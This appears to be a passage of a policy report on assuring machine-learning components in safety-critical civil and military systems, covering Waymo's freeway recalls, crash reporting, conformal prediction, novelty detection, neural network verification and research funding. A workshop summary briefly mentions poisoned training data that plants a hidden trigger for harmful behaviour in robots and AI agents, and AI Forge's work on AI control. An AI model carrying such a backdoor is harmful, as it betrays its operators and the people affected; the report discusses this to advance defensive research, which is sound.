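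On November 11 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets but kept operating on city streets. It also recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles for entering closed freeway lanes and failing to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

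Waymo told Sataua that the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have appeared in its injury statistics. The regulator was right to act on them anyway, because a car in a work zone can kill a road worker, and nobody should wait until such deaths are frequent enough to measure. Restricting the cars to city streets also preserved the service for which the evidence was strongest. But the earlier correction failed, so a company that wants to return to freeways should show that its new version handles both the old incidents and closures it has not encountered before.

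### Reporting incidents

Since 2021, federal regulators have required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. In 2024 they announced a consent order with the robotaxi company Cruise, which had failed to report fully on a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian. The reporting requirement is valuable, but the data is hard to use. Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 records and found only 977 separate incidents. Some companies had redacted entire crash descriptions. Companies also don't have to report mileage, so outsiders can't calculate crash rates for most of them.

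Teoh and colleagues recommend one clearly marked main record per crash, standard descriptions of damage, and monthly mileage by location. They also want each record to show whether the software or a person was driving just before impact. The IIHS president, David Harkey, says the current system is not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion. Even a better crash database would miss most cars that drive through a closed lane and hit nothing, so regulators also need reports of near misses.

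Weapons programs have a harder time building such a record. A service that flew 100 drones for 300 hours each a year would need 33 years to log a million hours. Most of those hours would come from training flights over familiar ranges, and the software would change many times. Much of the data would be secret, and there might be no count of human errors to compare it with.

Military safety rules are also built around mishaps that cause harm. If the detector labels a farmer's truck as an armored vehicle and an officer notices in time, there is no mishap to investigate, even though the next crew needs to know about the error. The database of failures and near misses proposed in the Senate committee's defense bill would help if Congress adopts it. Each entry should include the software version, the recorded input, the conditions, what the operator did, and the evidence that the output was wrong.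 The services would also have to record how often they used each system, or they would repeat the gap in the civil data. Crews will report their own near misses only if doing so does not count against them.

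## Choosing the research that would close the gaps

A squadron restricts where it uses the vehicle detector, labels hundreds of outputs a week and repeats tests after each retraining because engineers have no method for determining which photographs would have been enough to train the detector, or whether a particular box on the screen can be trusted. In their 2025 report, the National Academies turned such questions into a research agenda with ten gaps. The committee wants learned components to state their uncertainty about each input, recognize inputs outside their training, stay accurate when conditions change, and make errors traceable to their causes. Several of the gaps concern these abilities, and the others concern the data, proofs and whole-system tests that engineers need to check them.

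### How sure the detector is about one image

If the detector's uncertainty estimates were reliable, a drone crew could act on clear cases and send a second sensor to check doubtful ones. Its raw confidence scores are not reliable enough for this, because a network can give a wrong detection a high score.

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain how to add it to any trained model. Suppose the program will let the set omit the right label 1 percent of the time. The team takes 999 labeled images that played no part in training. For each one, it subtracts the detector's confidence in the correct label from 1, so a high score means that the detector was badly wrong. It then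 sorts the scores from smallest to largest and picks a threshold:

position of the threshold = (999 + 1) × (1 − 0.01) = 990

If the 990th smallest score is 0.92, the detector will list every label with a confidence of at least 0.08. It might list only "truck" for a sharp photograph and "truck or armored vehicle" for a blurred one.

If a new image comes from the same source as the 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, and 990 of those places are within the threshold. The set therefore contains the right label at least 99 percent of the time on average. This guarantee holds even for a poor model, but a poor model will produce sets too large to be useful.

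The target error rate holds only on average. By the formula that Angelopoulos and Bates give, a particular set of 999 images will usually produce an error rate between about 0.5 and 1.7 percent. And if 1 percent of landings are dusty, the detector could omit the right label on every dusty image and still meet the target. The team can calibrate separately for dust, but only if it has enough dusty images and the aircraft can detect dust. In the most general case, no method can guarantee coverage for every individual input.

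The 1 percent error rate also doesn't apply separately to the images for which the detector gives a single label. If it gives a single label for 2,000 of 10,000 images, all 100 permitted errors could be among them, and 5 percent of those labels would be wrong. Strict targets also require a lot of data. To allow one error in 10,000, the team needs at least 9,999 calibration images, which must be as independent as the trials in a reliability test.

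### What a shift does to the guarantee

The counting argument fails when new images no longer resemble the old ones. If the squadron moves to a region with unfamiliar trucks, and the detector's confidence in the right label falls below 0.08 for 15 percent of them, coverage drops to 85 percent. The threshold stays at 0.08, and the crew sees nothing unusual.

*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) gives an extreme example from medicine. Five models were trained to recognize chronic kidney disease using records from a hospital in India. For each patient, a model produced a set of possible diagnoses that was meant to contain the right one 90 percent of the time. The sets did so for 80 to 98 percent of other patients from that hospital, but for only 21 to 25 percent of 97 patients from a Boston hospital. One model gave a single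 diagnosis for each Boston patient and was right for 23.7 percent of them. Exactly that share had the disease, so the model probably classified every patient as having it.

The test was harsher than most real deployments. The Boston records lacked seven of the 24 inputs, which Eniolade filled in with typical values from India, and the disease was much rarer in the Boston data. The size of the drop is therefore a poor guide to how much coverage other systems would lose, but it shows that the sets can stay short, and so look confident, while coverage collapses.

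Newer methods reduce the problem. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, use unlabeled images from the new setting to adjust the threshold, and derive a minimum coverage that depends on the size of the shift. Their sets lose less coverage but contain more labels. A program would still have to bound the size of the shift in advance, which is hard when an enemy chooses it. In September 2026, *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* still warned that coverage is not guaranteed under a shift or within a subgroup.

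*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal prediction to drawing boxes around runways, a task close to the vehicle detector's. A box that cuts off a corner of the runway can spoil the aircraft's estimate of its position. Two standard networks scored 97 and 98 percent on the usual measure of overlap, but only about 1 percent on a stricter measure that also required the box to contain the whole runway. Conformal prediction enlarged the boxes by 11 to 16 percent in linear size, after which 74 to 77 percent contained the runway. That beat the study's target of 70 percent, but a landing system would need a far higher target and therefore larger boxes. The guarantee again depends on flight conditions that match the calibration images.

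Outside knowledge can sometimes catch a confident error. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a network to locate a runway's corners and estimate its uncertainty about each one. Those estimates can be badly wrong in unfamiliar conditions, so the team borrowed a check from satellite navigation. Software tests whether any position of the aircraft could make a runway of the known shape appear with its corners where the network put them, and rejects the answer if the mismatch is too large. The check would miss a set of wrong corners that happened to fit together. It also depends on survey measurements of the runway, and no such measurements exist for the next truck a system has to identify.

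The National Academies found no general way to represent uncertainty in more complicated outputs, such as the future paths of every vehicle on a road, and described current calibration methods for such outputs as ad hoc.

### Recognizing an unfamiliar vehicle

A detector that could recognize when an image was beyond its competence would be even more useful. The program could send it to a new region and rely on it to show "cannot assess" when a vehicle was unlike any in its training set. That output would give targeting software a trigger to hold fire. The unit could also collect the rejected images for the next retraining, an arrangement the National Academies call an "outer loop".

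A network learns only the features that helped it separate its training labels. If a new rocket launcher shares those features with a farm truck, the network represents the two almost identically, and software that examines this representation will detect nothing unusual.

Researchers usually set a novelty detector so that it handles 95 percent of one group correctly, either the familiar images or the unfamiliar ones, and then count its errors on the other group. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) lists results for common methods on small benchmark photographs, and most of them made errors on about 55 percent of the other group. Some did much worse. At a 55 percent error rate, a crew would either lose the vehicle detector on more than half of familiar images or get no warning on more than half of unfamiliar ones.

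Safety-critical uses need a stricter setting than 95 percent. *ICONIC-444* (2026) tested methods at 99 percent on a collection of 3.1 million industrial images, and most had error rates above 30 percent even on the easy categories, which included artificial images. According to the study, a method can also score above 90 percent on the field's usual summary measure and still perform badly at such strict settings.

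A program cannot simply buy the method with the best published score. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) compared methods across 17 kinds of image. The method with the lowest average failure rate failed 96 percent of the time on ImageNet. The method with the best worst-case result did badly on two other standard collections. Some benchmarks are also faulty. One test image that was supposed to be unfamiliar was a copy of an ImageNet picture.

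Retraining makes the choice harder. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tried 21 methods on 56 image classifiers and found that a method could be dependable for one type of shift but unreliable for another. Results also depended heavily on which classifier a method was paired with, so a novelty detector that worked with a vehicle detector needs to be tested again after the vehicle detector is retrained.

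Even after a correct alarm, the commander doesn't know whether the change in the images affects the results. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined eight prediction tasks disrupted by COVID-19. Standard indicators detected a shift in all eight, but their readings were almost unrelated to how much coverage each task lost (a correlation of at most 0.19, where 1 would be perfect).

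### Fog, netting and altered pixels

Robustness means staying accurate under a known range of disturbances. With a robust detector, a program could test in light and moderate fog and trust the results for the fog in between. It could also field the detector without expecting an enemy to defeat it with a few dollars' worth of paint.

Most research has studied a narrower problem, in which an attacker may change the brightness of every pixel, measured from 0 to 255, by a tiny amount. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for six networks trained with some of the best current methods for resisting such changes. For each photograph, software tried to prove that no permitted change could alter a correct answer.

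| Photographs | Permitted change per pixel | Correct on unaltered photographs | Proved correct under every permitted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object) | 2 levels | 84–85% | 60–66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 levels | 57–58% | 35% |
| TinyImageNet (many more kinds) | 1 level | 41–42% | 28% |

Making a network resist larger changes lowers its ordinary accuracy, which falls from about 84 percent in the first row to 58 percent in the second. Some of the remaining gap arises because proofs are slow. For one network in the first row, the software ran out of time on 14 percent of photographs, so the true share that resist every permitted change could be anywhere from 60 to 75 percent.

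These figures have little bearing on fog or camouflage, because fog changes many pixels by much more than eight levels, in patterns that depend on distance, and a camouflage net changes some pixels completely. Researchers have begun to study more natural changes. One set of problems in the 2026 competition covers movements of a robot's camera, but they are as small as a hundredth of a millimeter. Another uses a second network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits and checks whether a classifier still reads them correctly. The National Academies consider this second approach promising because a generator could learn what fog or snow does to an image, although the proof would cover only the fog that the generator had learned to make.

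The National Academies also want learning methods that account for changes in the mix of conditions. Ordinary training minimizes the error for one mix. The committee would rather developers keep the risk below a limit for every plausible mix, weighting each type of miss by the harm it could do. A single model that is safe for every mix may be so conservative that it performs badly, so the committee suggests switching between models as conditions change.

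### What a proof can cover

Unlike testing, formal verification can support a conclusion about every input in a stated range. An engineer specifies the range and a property that the output must have. The software then searches for a proof that the property always holds or an input that violates it.

The best-known early example is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks designed to keep drones from colliding with other aircraft. Each network takes five numbers describing the two aircraft and recommends one of five actions, such as a turn. A property to check might be that the network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. Each network is tiny, with 300 neurons and about 13,000 adjustable parameters. Even so, the original attempts to check ten such properties took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed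 just under two minutes for each check.

Verification tools start from the permitted range of each input and calculate the range of values that each neuron can take. The ranges become too wide because the tool doesn't fully track how values depend on one another. If a network subtracts a number between 0 and 1 from itself, the answer is always 0, but a tool that tracks only ranges will calculate a range of −1 to 1. Splitting the input range in half narrows this to between −0.5 and 0.5. Each round of splitting doubles the number of cases, so 30 rounds can produce more than a billion. Better tools track some of the dependencies, split only where it helps most and run many cases at once on graphics chips.

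The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94 percent of the problems in the main competition (3,164 of 3,373), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. But the competing teams vote on which sets of problems to include, and a program's own problems could be much harder. The networks ranged from a few hundred parameters to 138 million. One was a cut-down object detector for images only 52 pixels wide, whereas an aircraft's camera may produce images with millions of pixels.

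The tools can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 in the competition gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample; the winner did so once. A certifier would want the tool to produce a proof for a second, simpler program to check. The organizers hope to require such proofs eventually.

Small networks with physical inputs are the best candidates for proof. If a controller uses six measurements such as speed and height, an engineer can write down the dangerous combinations and ask for a proof over the whole range. Ladner and colleagues include problems of this kind with networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. The same tools could check a small network inside a runtime monitor or fallback controller. Since nobody can define a truck in pixels, a proof about the vehicle detector can cover only small changes to one photograph, not a photograph taken two seconds later from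 another angle.

Proofs for general-purpose models are further off. One set of problems in the competition involves small networks that screen sentences, such as those containing dangerous medical requests. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proof covers only the screening network, which has about 4,000 parameters. If the language model represents a dangerous request badly, the screening network will let it through even though the proof holds.

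### Enough data, and the cause of an error

The program office cannot yet write a data requirement that justifies how much data is enough. Suppose it lists six heights, four kinds of light, four kinds of weather, ten regions and 20 vehicle types. That makes 19,200 combinations, or 576,000 images at 30 per combination. If a tool could show that only pairs of conditions affected the detector, a few hundred well-chosen combinations might be enough. If it showed that soil color also mattered, even the full list would be inadequate.

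Existing tools help engineers see how a collection of images varies, but the National Academies describe the classical ones as only a start. The Academies want software that can describe variation in terms people use, such as "trucks under trees", and compare it with the variation engineers expect in the operating domain. They also ask whether anyone can estimate how many kinds of object are missing from a training set. With reliable answers, an office could reject an inadequate dataset before paying to train on it.

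Traceability would help contractors diagnose errors. If the detector labels an ambulance as an armored vehicle, the contractor needs to know whether the cause was a bad label, a type of vehicle missing from the training data or a feature of the background. Some methods highlight the parts of an image that influenced the output, and others identify the training examples behind it. The National Academies compare both to debugging tools and find them too labor-intensive to use at scale. Developers can also break a misleading pattern in the training images if they anticipate it, for example by photographing military vehicles off the road and farm trucks on it. Methods that learn true causes often need controlled experiments, which may be impractical when the subject is an enemy's equipment.

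The recent COVID-19 study of conformal prediction suggests that explanations could help predict losses of coverage. It measured how much each model relied on its single most important input. Across 16 tasks, models that relied more on that input tended to lose more coverage, with a correlation of 0.85. Sixteen tasks are few, and a correlation does not show that spreading a model's reliance over more inputs would protect it. But a program could make this measurement before fielding a system, which it cannot do with the standard shift indicators. The method would need some adaptation for images, since a single pixel is not comparable to an input such as a price or a date.

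### The 2025 workshop

In February 2025, researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program met with other specialists at the University of Pennsylvania. Their report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), broadly agrees with the National Academies about what current methods can do. Testing gives no formal guarantee. Proofs do not scale well and rarely cover properties that depend on what an image means. Statistical guarantees can miss rare events and tend to fail when the data distribution shifts. Monitors seldom have a correct answer to check against while the system is running. The participants stand to gain from more research funding, but many of them work on these methods, which makes their admissions about the limits more credible.

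The workshop gave more attention than the National Academies to defining safety. A requirement such as "never exceed the speed limit" is easy to formalize, but participants had no language that could combine absolute rules, error rates and ideas such as "do not alarm the passengers". They also said that guarantees are hard to combine. Proving that ordinary software is correct whenever its input is correct helps little if a learned component supplies a wrong input 1 percent of the time.

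Some participants worried that designing for the worst case could make systems so cautious that they became less safe. For example, a helicopter that refuses every dusty landing site may run short of fuel. Others wanted more research on poisoned training data, which an attacker could use to plant a signal that triggers harmful behavior in robots and AI agents. They considered such poisoning less well studied than attacks through a model's instructions. They also said that strong mathematical limits on a language model's behavior were hard to obtain in practice.

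### What general progress in AI has changed

Since the National Academies' cutoff at the end of 2024, AI has made some of the research much faster, and a small team can now produce in weeks what used to take a research group years. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to build Vibecheck in two months, and it came second in the 2026 verification competition. It settled 3,108 problems, only 56 fewer than the winner, and had no incorrect results. One of the researchers, Stanley Bak, is a verification specialist, and the tool drew on published techniques, so a beginner might not have managed it.

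Neural network verification has grown too. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 main sets of problems. A year later there were 13 tools and 24 sets. More capable language models should also help engineers draft formal requirements and invent test scenarios, two uses the workshop participants suggested. Image generators can supply pictures of rare conditions.

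The network with 138 million parameters comes from a 2022 set of problems, and the models that armed forces want to use have since grown far larger. For general-purpose models, the gap between what people deploy and what they can verify has probably widened.

Progress has also done little to improve methods that rely on old data to judge new conditions. The poor results on unfamiliar images are from 2026, and *ICONIC-444* notes that a more complex model does not necessarily do better at this task. Training on a much wider range of images should leave fewer vehicles unfamiliar, but the National Academies treat the size of that benefit as an open question, and even a better model cannot learn from its training data what an enemy will build next year.

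### Which gaps hold up the most decisions

One way to set priorities is to count how many of a program's main decisions depend on each gap. The seven main decisions are whether to use a learned component, what data to buy, how to design fallbacks, what to test, what to show operators, whether to approve the system and when to retrain it.

| Research need | Decisions that wait on it | A result that programs could use |
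|---|---|---|
| Data specification | Use, data, tests, approval, retraining (5) | A method that predicts, before testing, where a detector will fail |
| Recognizing unfamiliar inputs | Fallbacks, display, approval, retraining (4) | Error rates below 1 percent at the 99 percent setting, on the program's own images and after retraining |
| Uncertainty that survives a shift | Fallbacks, display, approval (3) | Stated error rates that hold in a region left out of calibration |
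| Evaluation of whole systems | Tests, approval, retraining (3) | A measure of how well a system recovers from the unexpected |
| Robustness | Use, approval (2) | Accuracy that holds in real fog and against a new red team |
| Traceability | Data, retraining (2) | A tool that names the training images behind an error, confirmed by retraining without them |
| Formal verification | Fallbacks, approval (2) | Proofs for larger networks that a second program can check |

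The count is a judgment and gives every decision equal weight. For a weapon, research on recognizing unfamiliar inputs should probably come first, because the weapon can't hold fire on an unfamiliar input unless it recognizes it as one. But the novelty detectors used for this also depend on varied training data, which is a reason to start with data specification.

Formal verification is near the bottom of the table even though its progress is the easiest to see. It has standard problems, an annual competition and public scores, which attract researchers. The National Academies found few benchmark datasets for safety-critical learning and want more. Each new dataset would divide a task into scenarios and specify how much harm an error could do in each one. A developer could then no longer win by raising a detector's average score with better results on clear days while it still missed trucks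 in dust.

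## Deciding how much to spend on assurance research and who should pay

A shared benchmark that scored detectors by the harm their errors could do would help every program that buys one, but no single program has much reason to pay for it. The case for dedicated assurance research, meaning research with its own budget outside the programs that field systems, generalizes from examples like this. It has four premises:

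- Lack of evidence holds back the use of learned components in safety-critical systems.
- Better methods would supply that evidence.
- Companies will not develop enough of these methods, because competitors would share the benefits and because military conditions are rare, secret and hostile.
- Programs working to a deadline will not pay for research that helps only later programs.

If all four are true, useful research will go undone unless a government or a charity pays for it.

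*Assured Autonomy* (2020), the report of a series of workshops, had already called for a national research strategy for assurance. The two research agendas of 2025, from the National Academies and from a University of Pennsylvania workshop, make similar cases but are less independent of each other than they look. Open Philanthropy paid for the National Academies study and helped fund the National Science Foundation (NSF) program whose researchers met at the workshop. George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania chaired the study committee and attended the workshop. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be, and each premise is worth checking against what programs and companies have done.

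### Does missing evidence hold up fielding?

In civil aviation, a regulator can refuse a certificate, and developers have so far fitted learned components into the conventional process only up to level C. A better way of showing that a network is safe could allow uses that are ruled out today.

A military official can accept the risk instead. Central Command used a language model in targeting during the Iran campaign, although the Pentagon has published no error rate for it. When military programs stall, other causes are often enough to explain the delay. The Pentagon announced the Replicator initiative in 2023 to field large numbers of cheap drones. The initiative was struggling by 2025, which Defense One (2026) attributes to congressional criticism over stalled progress and the lack of a permanent home or consistent funding. DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, adds that the initiative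 had trouble meeting its fielding targets and that the Wall Street Journal exposed a string of test failures. Assurance research might have helped with the test failures, but it would not have provided consistent funding.

Missing evidence seldom stops the Pentagon from fielding a learned component in a weapon, but it means that the official who approves the component has to guess at the risk and the crew has to guess how far to trust its output. Assurance research for weapons would therefore mainly reduce deaths and improve the use of equipment, and would only sometimes speed up delivery. DARPA's *AI Forge*, which describes a new program run jointly with the NSF, presents it only as a hypothesis that early research shared among companies can speed up the use of AI by industry and federal agencies.

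### Better methods or better models

Research that gave programs strong design evidence would remove most of their detection testing, because such evidence can cut the number of successful detections an office needs from almost 30,000 to about 8,300. Other gaps may never close, since no research can predict which decoy an enemy will build next year.

A skeptic can reply that newer models will make much of the research unnecessary. Models have improved so fast that a method designed for today's networks may be obsolete before any program can use it. *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026), a report for the New Lines Institute, a Washington think tank, quotes a researcher's warning that a new type of model could send work on interpreting networks back to "square one". AI agents are also making research cheaper. The verification tool Vibecheck, for example, took two months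 to develop. A government that waited three years might get the same results for much less money, and would know which kind of model to study.

Programs still have to demonstrate that a more accurate model is reliable. If a detector becomes ten times more reliable, proving it takes about ten times as much testing. As failures become rarer, programs therefore depend more on evidence other than failure counts. Waiting for better models also has risks, because armed forces are already fielding these systems.

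The skeptic's point is still a good reason to prefer research that would remain useful if the model changed. Labeled images from a test range, records of faults, and monitors that check only how an aircraft behaves would all qualify, but a technique that works on only one network design might not.

### What companies will pay for

AI companies can have commercial reasons to invest in safety. A company whose model invents facts loses customers, and a driverless-taxi company that injures people can lose its permit. Waymo achieved its low injury rate as a private company. *Science of Safe AI*, the report of the 2025 workshop, therefore generalizes too far when it argues that the AI industry gives safety a lower priority because its value is hard to turn into revenue. Eight leading AI companies also took part in the workshop that defined AI Forge's research challenges, according to a DARPA request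 for information. A public program that repeated their work would waste money.

Companies can also share the cost of research that benefits them all, as Airbus and Boeing do through AVSI. In Germany, SafeTRANS's *Roadmap on Foundations for Safety and Explainability of AI based Safety-Critical Applications* (2023) warns that without methods to establish safety, the public will lose confidence in AI-based systems and businesses will lose markets. If so, businesses have a reason to help pay for research on those methods.

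Companies have less commercial incentive to prepare their systems for conditions that customers seldom meet. Carchidi recounts that when a power cut in December 2025 knocked out traffic signals in San Francisco, a number of Waymo cars stopped in the street, apparently overwhelming the company's remote staff. Waymo had a commercial reason to fix that problem, but no taxi company has one to photograph trucks under camouflage nets, and many of the people who could use such photographs lack permission to see them. Anyone who discovers how to tell when training data is sufficient will also struggle to charge everyone who uses the discovery.

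DARPA (2026) accepts roughly this division of labor. In its report on AI Forge, the agency promises to complement commercial efforts with research "unique to national security needs", and to reduce the risks enough that companies will later invest too. NSPM-11, the White House's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, also directs agencies to form partnerships that may support joint security research "that the private sector cannot undertake alone". There is therefore a good case for spending public money on assurance research for military conditions and on methods that anyone may use, but a poor case for spending it on the everyday reliability of commercial models.

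### Why one program will not pay

Suppose a $100 million research project has a one in five chance of producing the design evidence described above. Success would spare each detector program about 21,700 test approaches. If an instrumented approach costs $2,000, each program would save about $43.3 million. For one program, the expected saving is a fifth of that, or less than $9 million, so its manager would be foolish to pay for the project. Twelve programs together would come out slightly ahead:

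expected saving = chance of success × saving per program × number of programs = 0.2 × $43.3 million × 12 ≈ $104 million

The cost and the odds are invented, and the calculation leaves out any lives saved. It also leaves out time, which makes the research a worse investment for an individual program. If the research takes six years, a detector program that finishes in two will save nothing. The programs that would benefit may not exist yet, so they have no managers to argue for the money.

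Pentagon incentives have the same effect. Leaders of the Pace-Setting Projects report every month on speed, and a Pentagon official described the 2027 drone budget as innovation "in terms of weeks", according to DefenseScoop (2026). The research agencies have limited patience too. DARPA's program managers serve fixed terms (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency*), so a question that takes ten years to answer needs a sponsor that will be there longer than any one manager.

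This premise is the best supported of the four, though it has exceptions. A program will pay for research that solves its own problem before its deadline, such as work on a monitor for the aircraft it is building.

### What earlier programs produced

The closest precedent is DARPA's Assured Autonomy program, which began in 2018. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* describes the goal of "continual assurance", in which engineers establish safety provisionally during design, then keep monitoring and reassessing it as the system and its surroundings change. Older safety standards assume that a system stops learning once it enters service. According to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, the program was meant to produce free public tools that defense and commercial engineers could build into their design software. A team from Collins Aerospace, Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University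 of Minnesota set out to develop assurance cases that a computer can check, software that generates runtime monitors, and ways of verifying networks.

Some of this work led to working demonstrations. The taxiing network that Cofer and colleagues kept safe with monitors, even when it was defective, came from the Collins team. Another contract supported *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023), which uses Gaussian process regression, a statistical technique, to calculate how much confidence a learned component deserves. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) extended such estimates to whole systems and applied them to a real autonomous aviation system, where the estimates could help decide when to reduce risk during operation. Pai later wrote the emergency-braking analysis. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for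 Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) credits the program with advancing the field.

It is much less clear whether any of it reached troops. The Pentagon's operational test office featured the program on its website in May 2022 (DOT&E, *Assured Autonomy*, 2022). That suggests testers were interested, but it does not show that a fielded system depends on the tools.

The program's total cost is also unclear from the public record. SRI, a research institute and one of the contractors, lists $2.02 million for its share in *ALES in Assured Autonomy (DARPA)*. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) shows the agency's applied-research project on AI growing from $69.2 million in fiscal 2018 to a requested $161.2 million in fiscal 2020, but that project covered many programs. These figures are not enough to calculate what a useful result cost.

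The NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program chose its projects in 2023 and 2024, with Open Philanthropy and a related foundation, Good Ventures, as partners. The NSF reported that the first round of awards totaled $10.9 million. Most of the chosen researchers came from control theory, formal methods and the engineering of computer-controlled machines, and the workshop brought them together with specialists in machine learning and language. About 80 people are on the workshop's participant list, nearly all from universities and a few from the NSF, NASA, IBM and the software company Galois. None listed an armed service or a weapons program as their employer. A basic research program need not invite weapons buyers, but somebody has to bring them together with the researchers later.

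Newer programs try to shorten that distance. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) describes an effort to build an AI red team for battlefield systems, with exercises involving ground and air drones. The services may find a standing team easier to adopt than research tools, because the team can test a system without the program office having to learn a new method.

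AI Forge is too new to judge. In late August 2026, GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a page on the program's research forum, listed 129 participating institutions but no open challenges, active projects or published outcomes. The program's subjects are interpretability (working out how a model reaches its outputs), AI control, and robustness against attack. They do not include specifying training data or recognizing unfamiliar inputs, although more of a detector program's decisions depend on those two than on anything else. AI Forge may do more for buyers of general-purpose models than for detector programs.

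The objection that defense research often fails to reach programs has some merit, but some research does reach them. The Air Force Research Laboratory helped develop Auto GCAS, which has saved at least 12 pilots. That research had an advantage over Assured Autonomy because it targeted one kind of crash that a particular service wanted to stop.

Carchidi suggests another explanation, borrowed from the defense analyst Mary Cummings. The Pentagon grades technology on a nine-level readiness scale, from basic research at the bottom to proven use at the top. Drones had 30 years of sustained military research and development, whereas generative AI had none and went from the laboratory to commercial release without the middle levels, where engineers test a technology in increasingly realistic conditions. Assurance methods can skip the same levels. A sponsor could prevent this by reserving, say, a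 fifth of each grant for a program office to try the method on a real system and report whether it changed a decision.

### How much the Pentagon spends now

Lugo and Davis report that the Pentagon requested about $1.8 billion for AI in fiscal 2025 and $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI in fiscal 2026. The second figure also covers autonomous vehicles, so the two are not directly comparable. The amount for assurance research cannot be separated from either published total.

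| Request | Amount | Why it does not reveal assurance spending |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and AI, fiscal 2026 | $13.4 billion | Its main categories are drones, maritime systems, and AI infrastructure and integration |
| DARPA's Advanced Enabling Technologies, fiscal 2026 | $345.6 million | It combines AI with electronics, quantum science, materials and cybersecurity |
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, fiscal 2027 | $54.6 billion | It covers buying, operating and maintaining uncrewed systems, and training people to use them |
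| Sovereign AI Infrastructure, fiscal 2027 | $4.2 billion | It pays for the military's own AI infrastructure |

The DARPA figure comes from HigherGov's *Advanced Enabling Technologies*, and the last one from Defence Blog. Tests of a drone's vehicle detector could come under several of these headings or none. CSET's older study, *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, found that estimates of research spending varied with the definition used. More than two-thirds of the money for AI-related science and technology also counted as autonomy research, while less than a third of the autonomy money was related to AI.

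Even money labelled "research and development" may go mostly to other things. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which absorbed Replicator, received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reports that the department requested the group's $54.6 billion for 2027 as research and development money, which it may also spend on equipment. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that nearly all of it would go to procurement, operations, training and upkeep. An official quoted by DefenseScoop said the wider drone budget, which he put at $70 billion, was going into existing systems and technologies.

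Much of this money may never arrive. All but $1 billion of the group's request depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by a simple majority. Breaking Defense called this a gamble in April, since Democrats might win a chamber of Congress in November. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that progress on drones, munitions and other priorities needs steady increases and will not come from "one-time infusions of cash alone". The committee's version of the bill moved nearly $69 billion of requested one-time spending into the regular budget, according to its *Defense, 2027*. The committee was not writing about assurance research, but its reasoning applies even more strongly to research, because a university cannot promise a doctoral student five years of work with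 one year of funding.

### An order to prioritize, without a sum

NSPM-11, the closest thing to a current presidential policy on this research, directs that agencies "shall prioritize" research and development on technologies for reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability. It does not specify a funding amount, deadline or lead agency for the work, although neighboring clauses give officials 120 days to write a training curriculum and an assurance strategy. The memorandum is subject to the availability of appropriations, because a president cannot spend money that Congress has not provided.

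Research managers can still cite the clause when arguing over next year's budget, and Congress can use it to ask each agency which work it has given higher priority. But an agency could appear to comply by relabeling existing work, and nobody outside the agency would notice without a baseline for current spending.

### The New Lines proposal

Carchidi proposes that federal agencies invest $200 million in the first year and more in each of the next four, for a total of about $1.5 billion. If the budget grew at a constant rate, it would rise about 20 percent a year and reach roughly $420 million in the fifth. The White House's National AI Initiative Office would coordinate the spending. The NSF would also set up a research institute with $80 million to $100 million over five years, compared with the usual $20 million or so.

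The $1.5 billion would go to neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules or logic. Carchidi argues that machine learning alone cannot guarantee performance, and that safety-critical systems need parts that people can understand, audit and correct. Companies already spend enormous sums on machine learning, so a modest public program could hedge against its failure. Carchidi concedes that neuro-symbolic AI is a long shot, but notes that neural networks were one too when the NSF funded early work on them in the 1980s.

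Hedging is a good reason to fund this research, but not to spend the whole sum on it. Rules help most when a system already has the right facts. A rule against striking hospitals can rely on a map, but if the network misclassifies a farmer's truck as an armored vehicle, the system will apply its rules correctly to false information.

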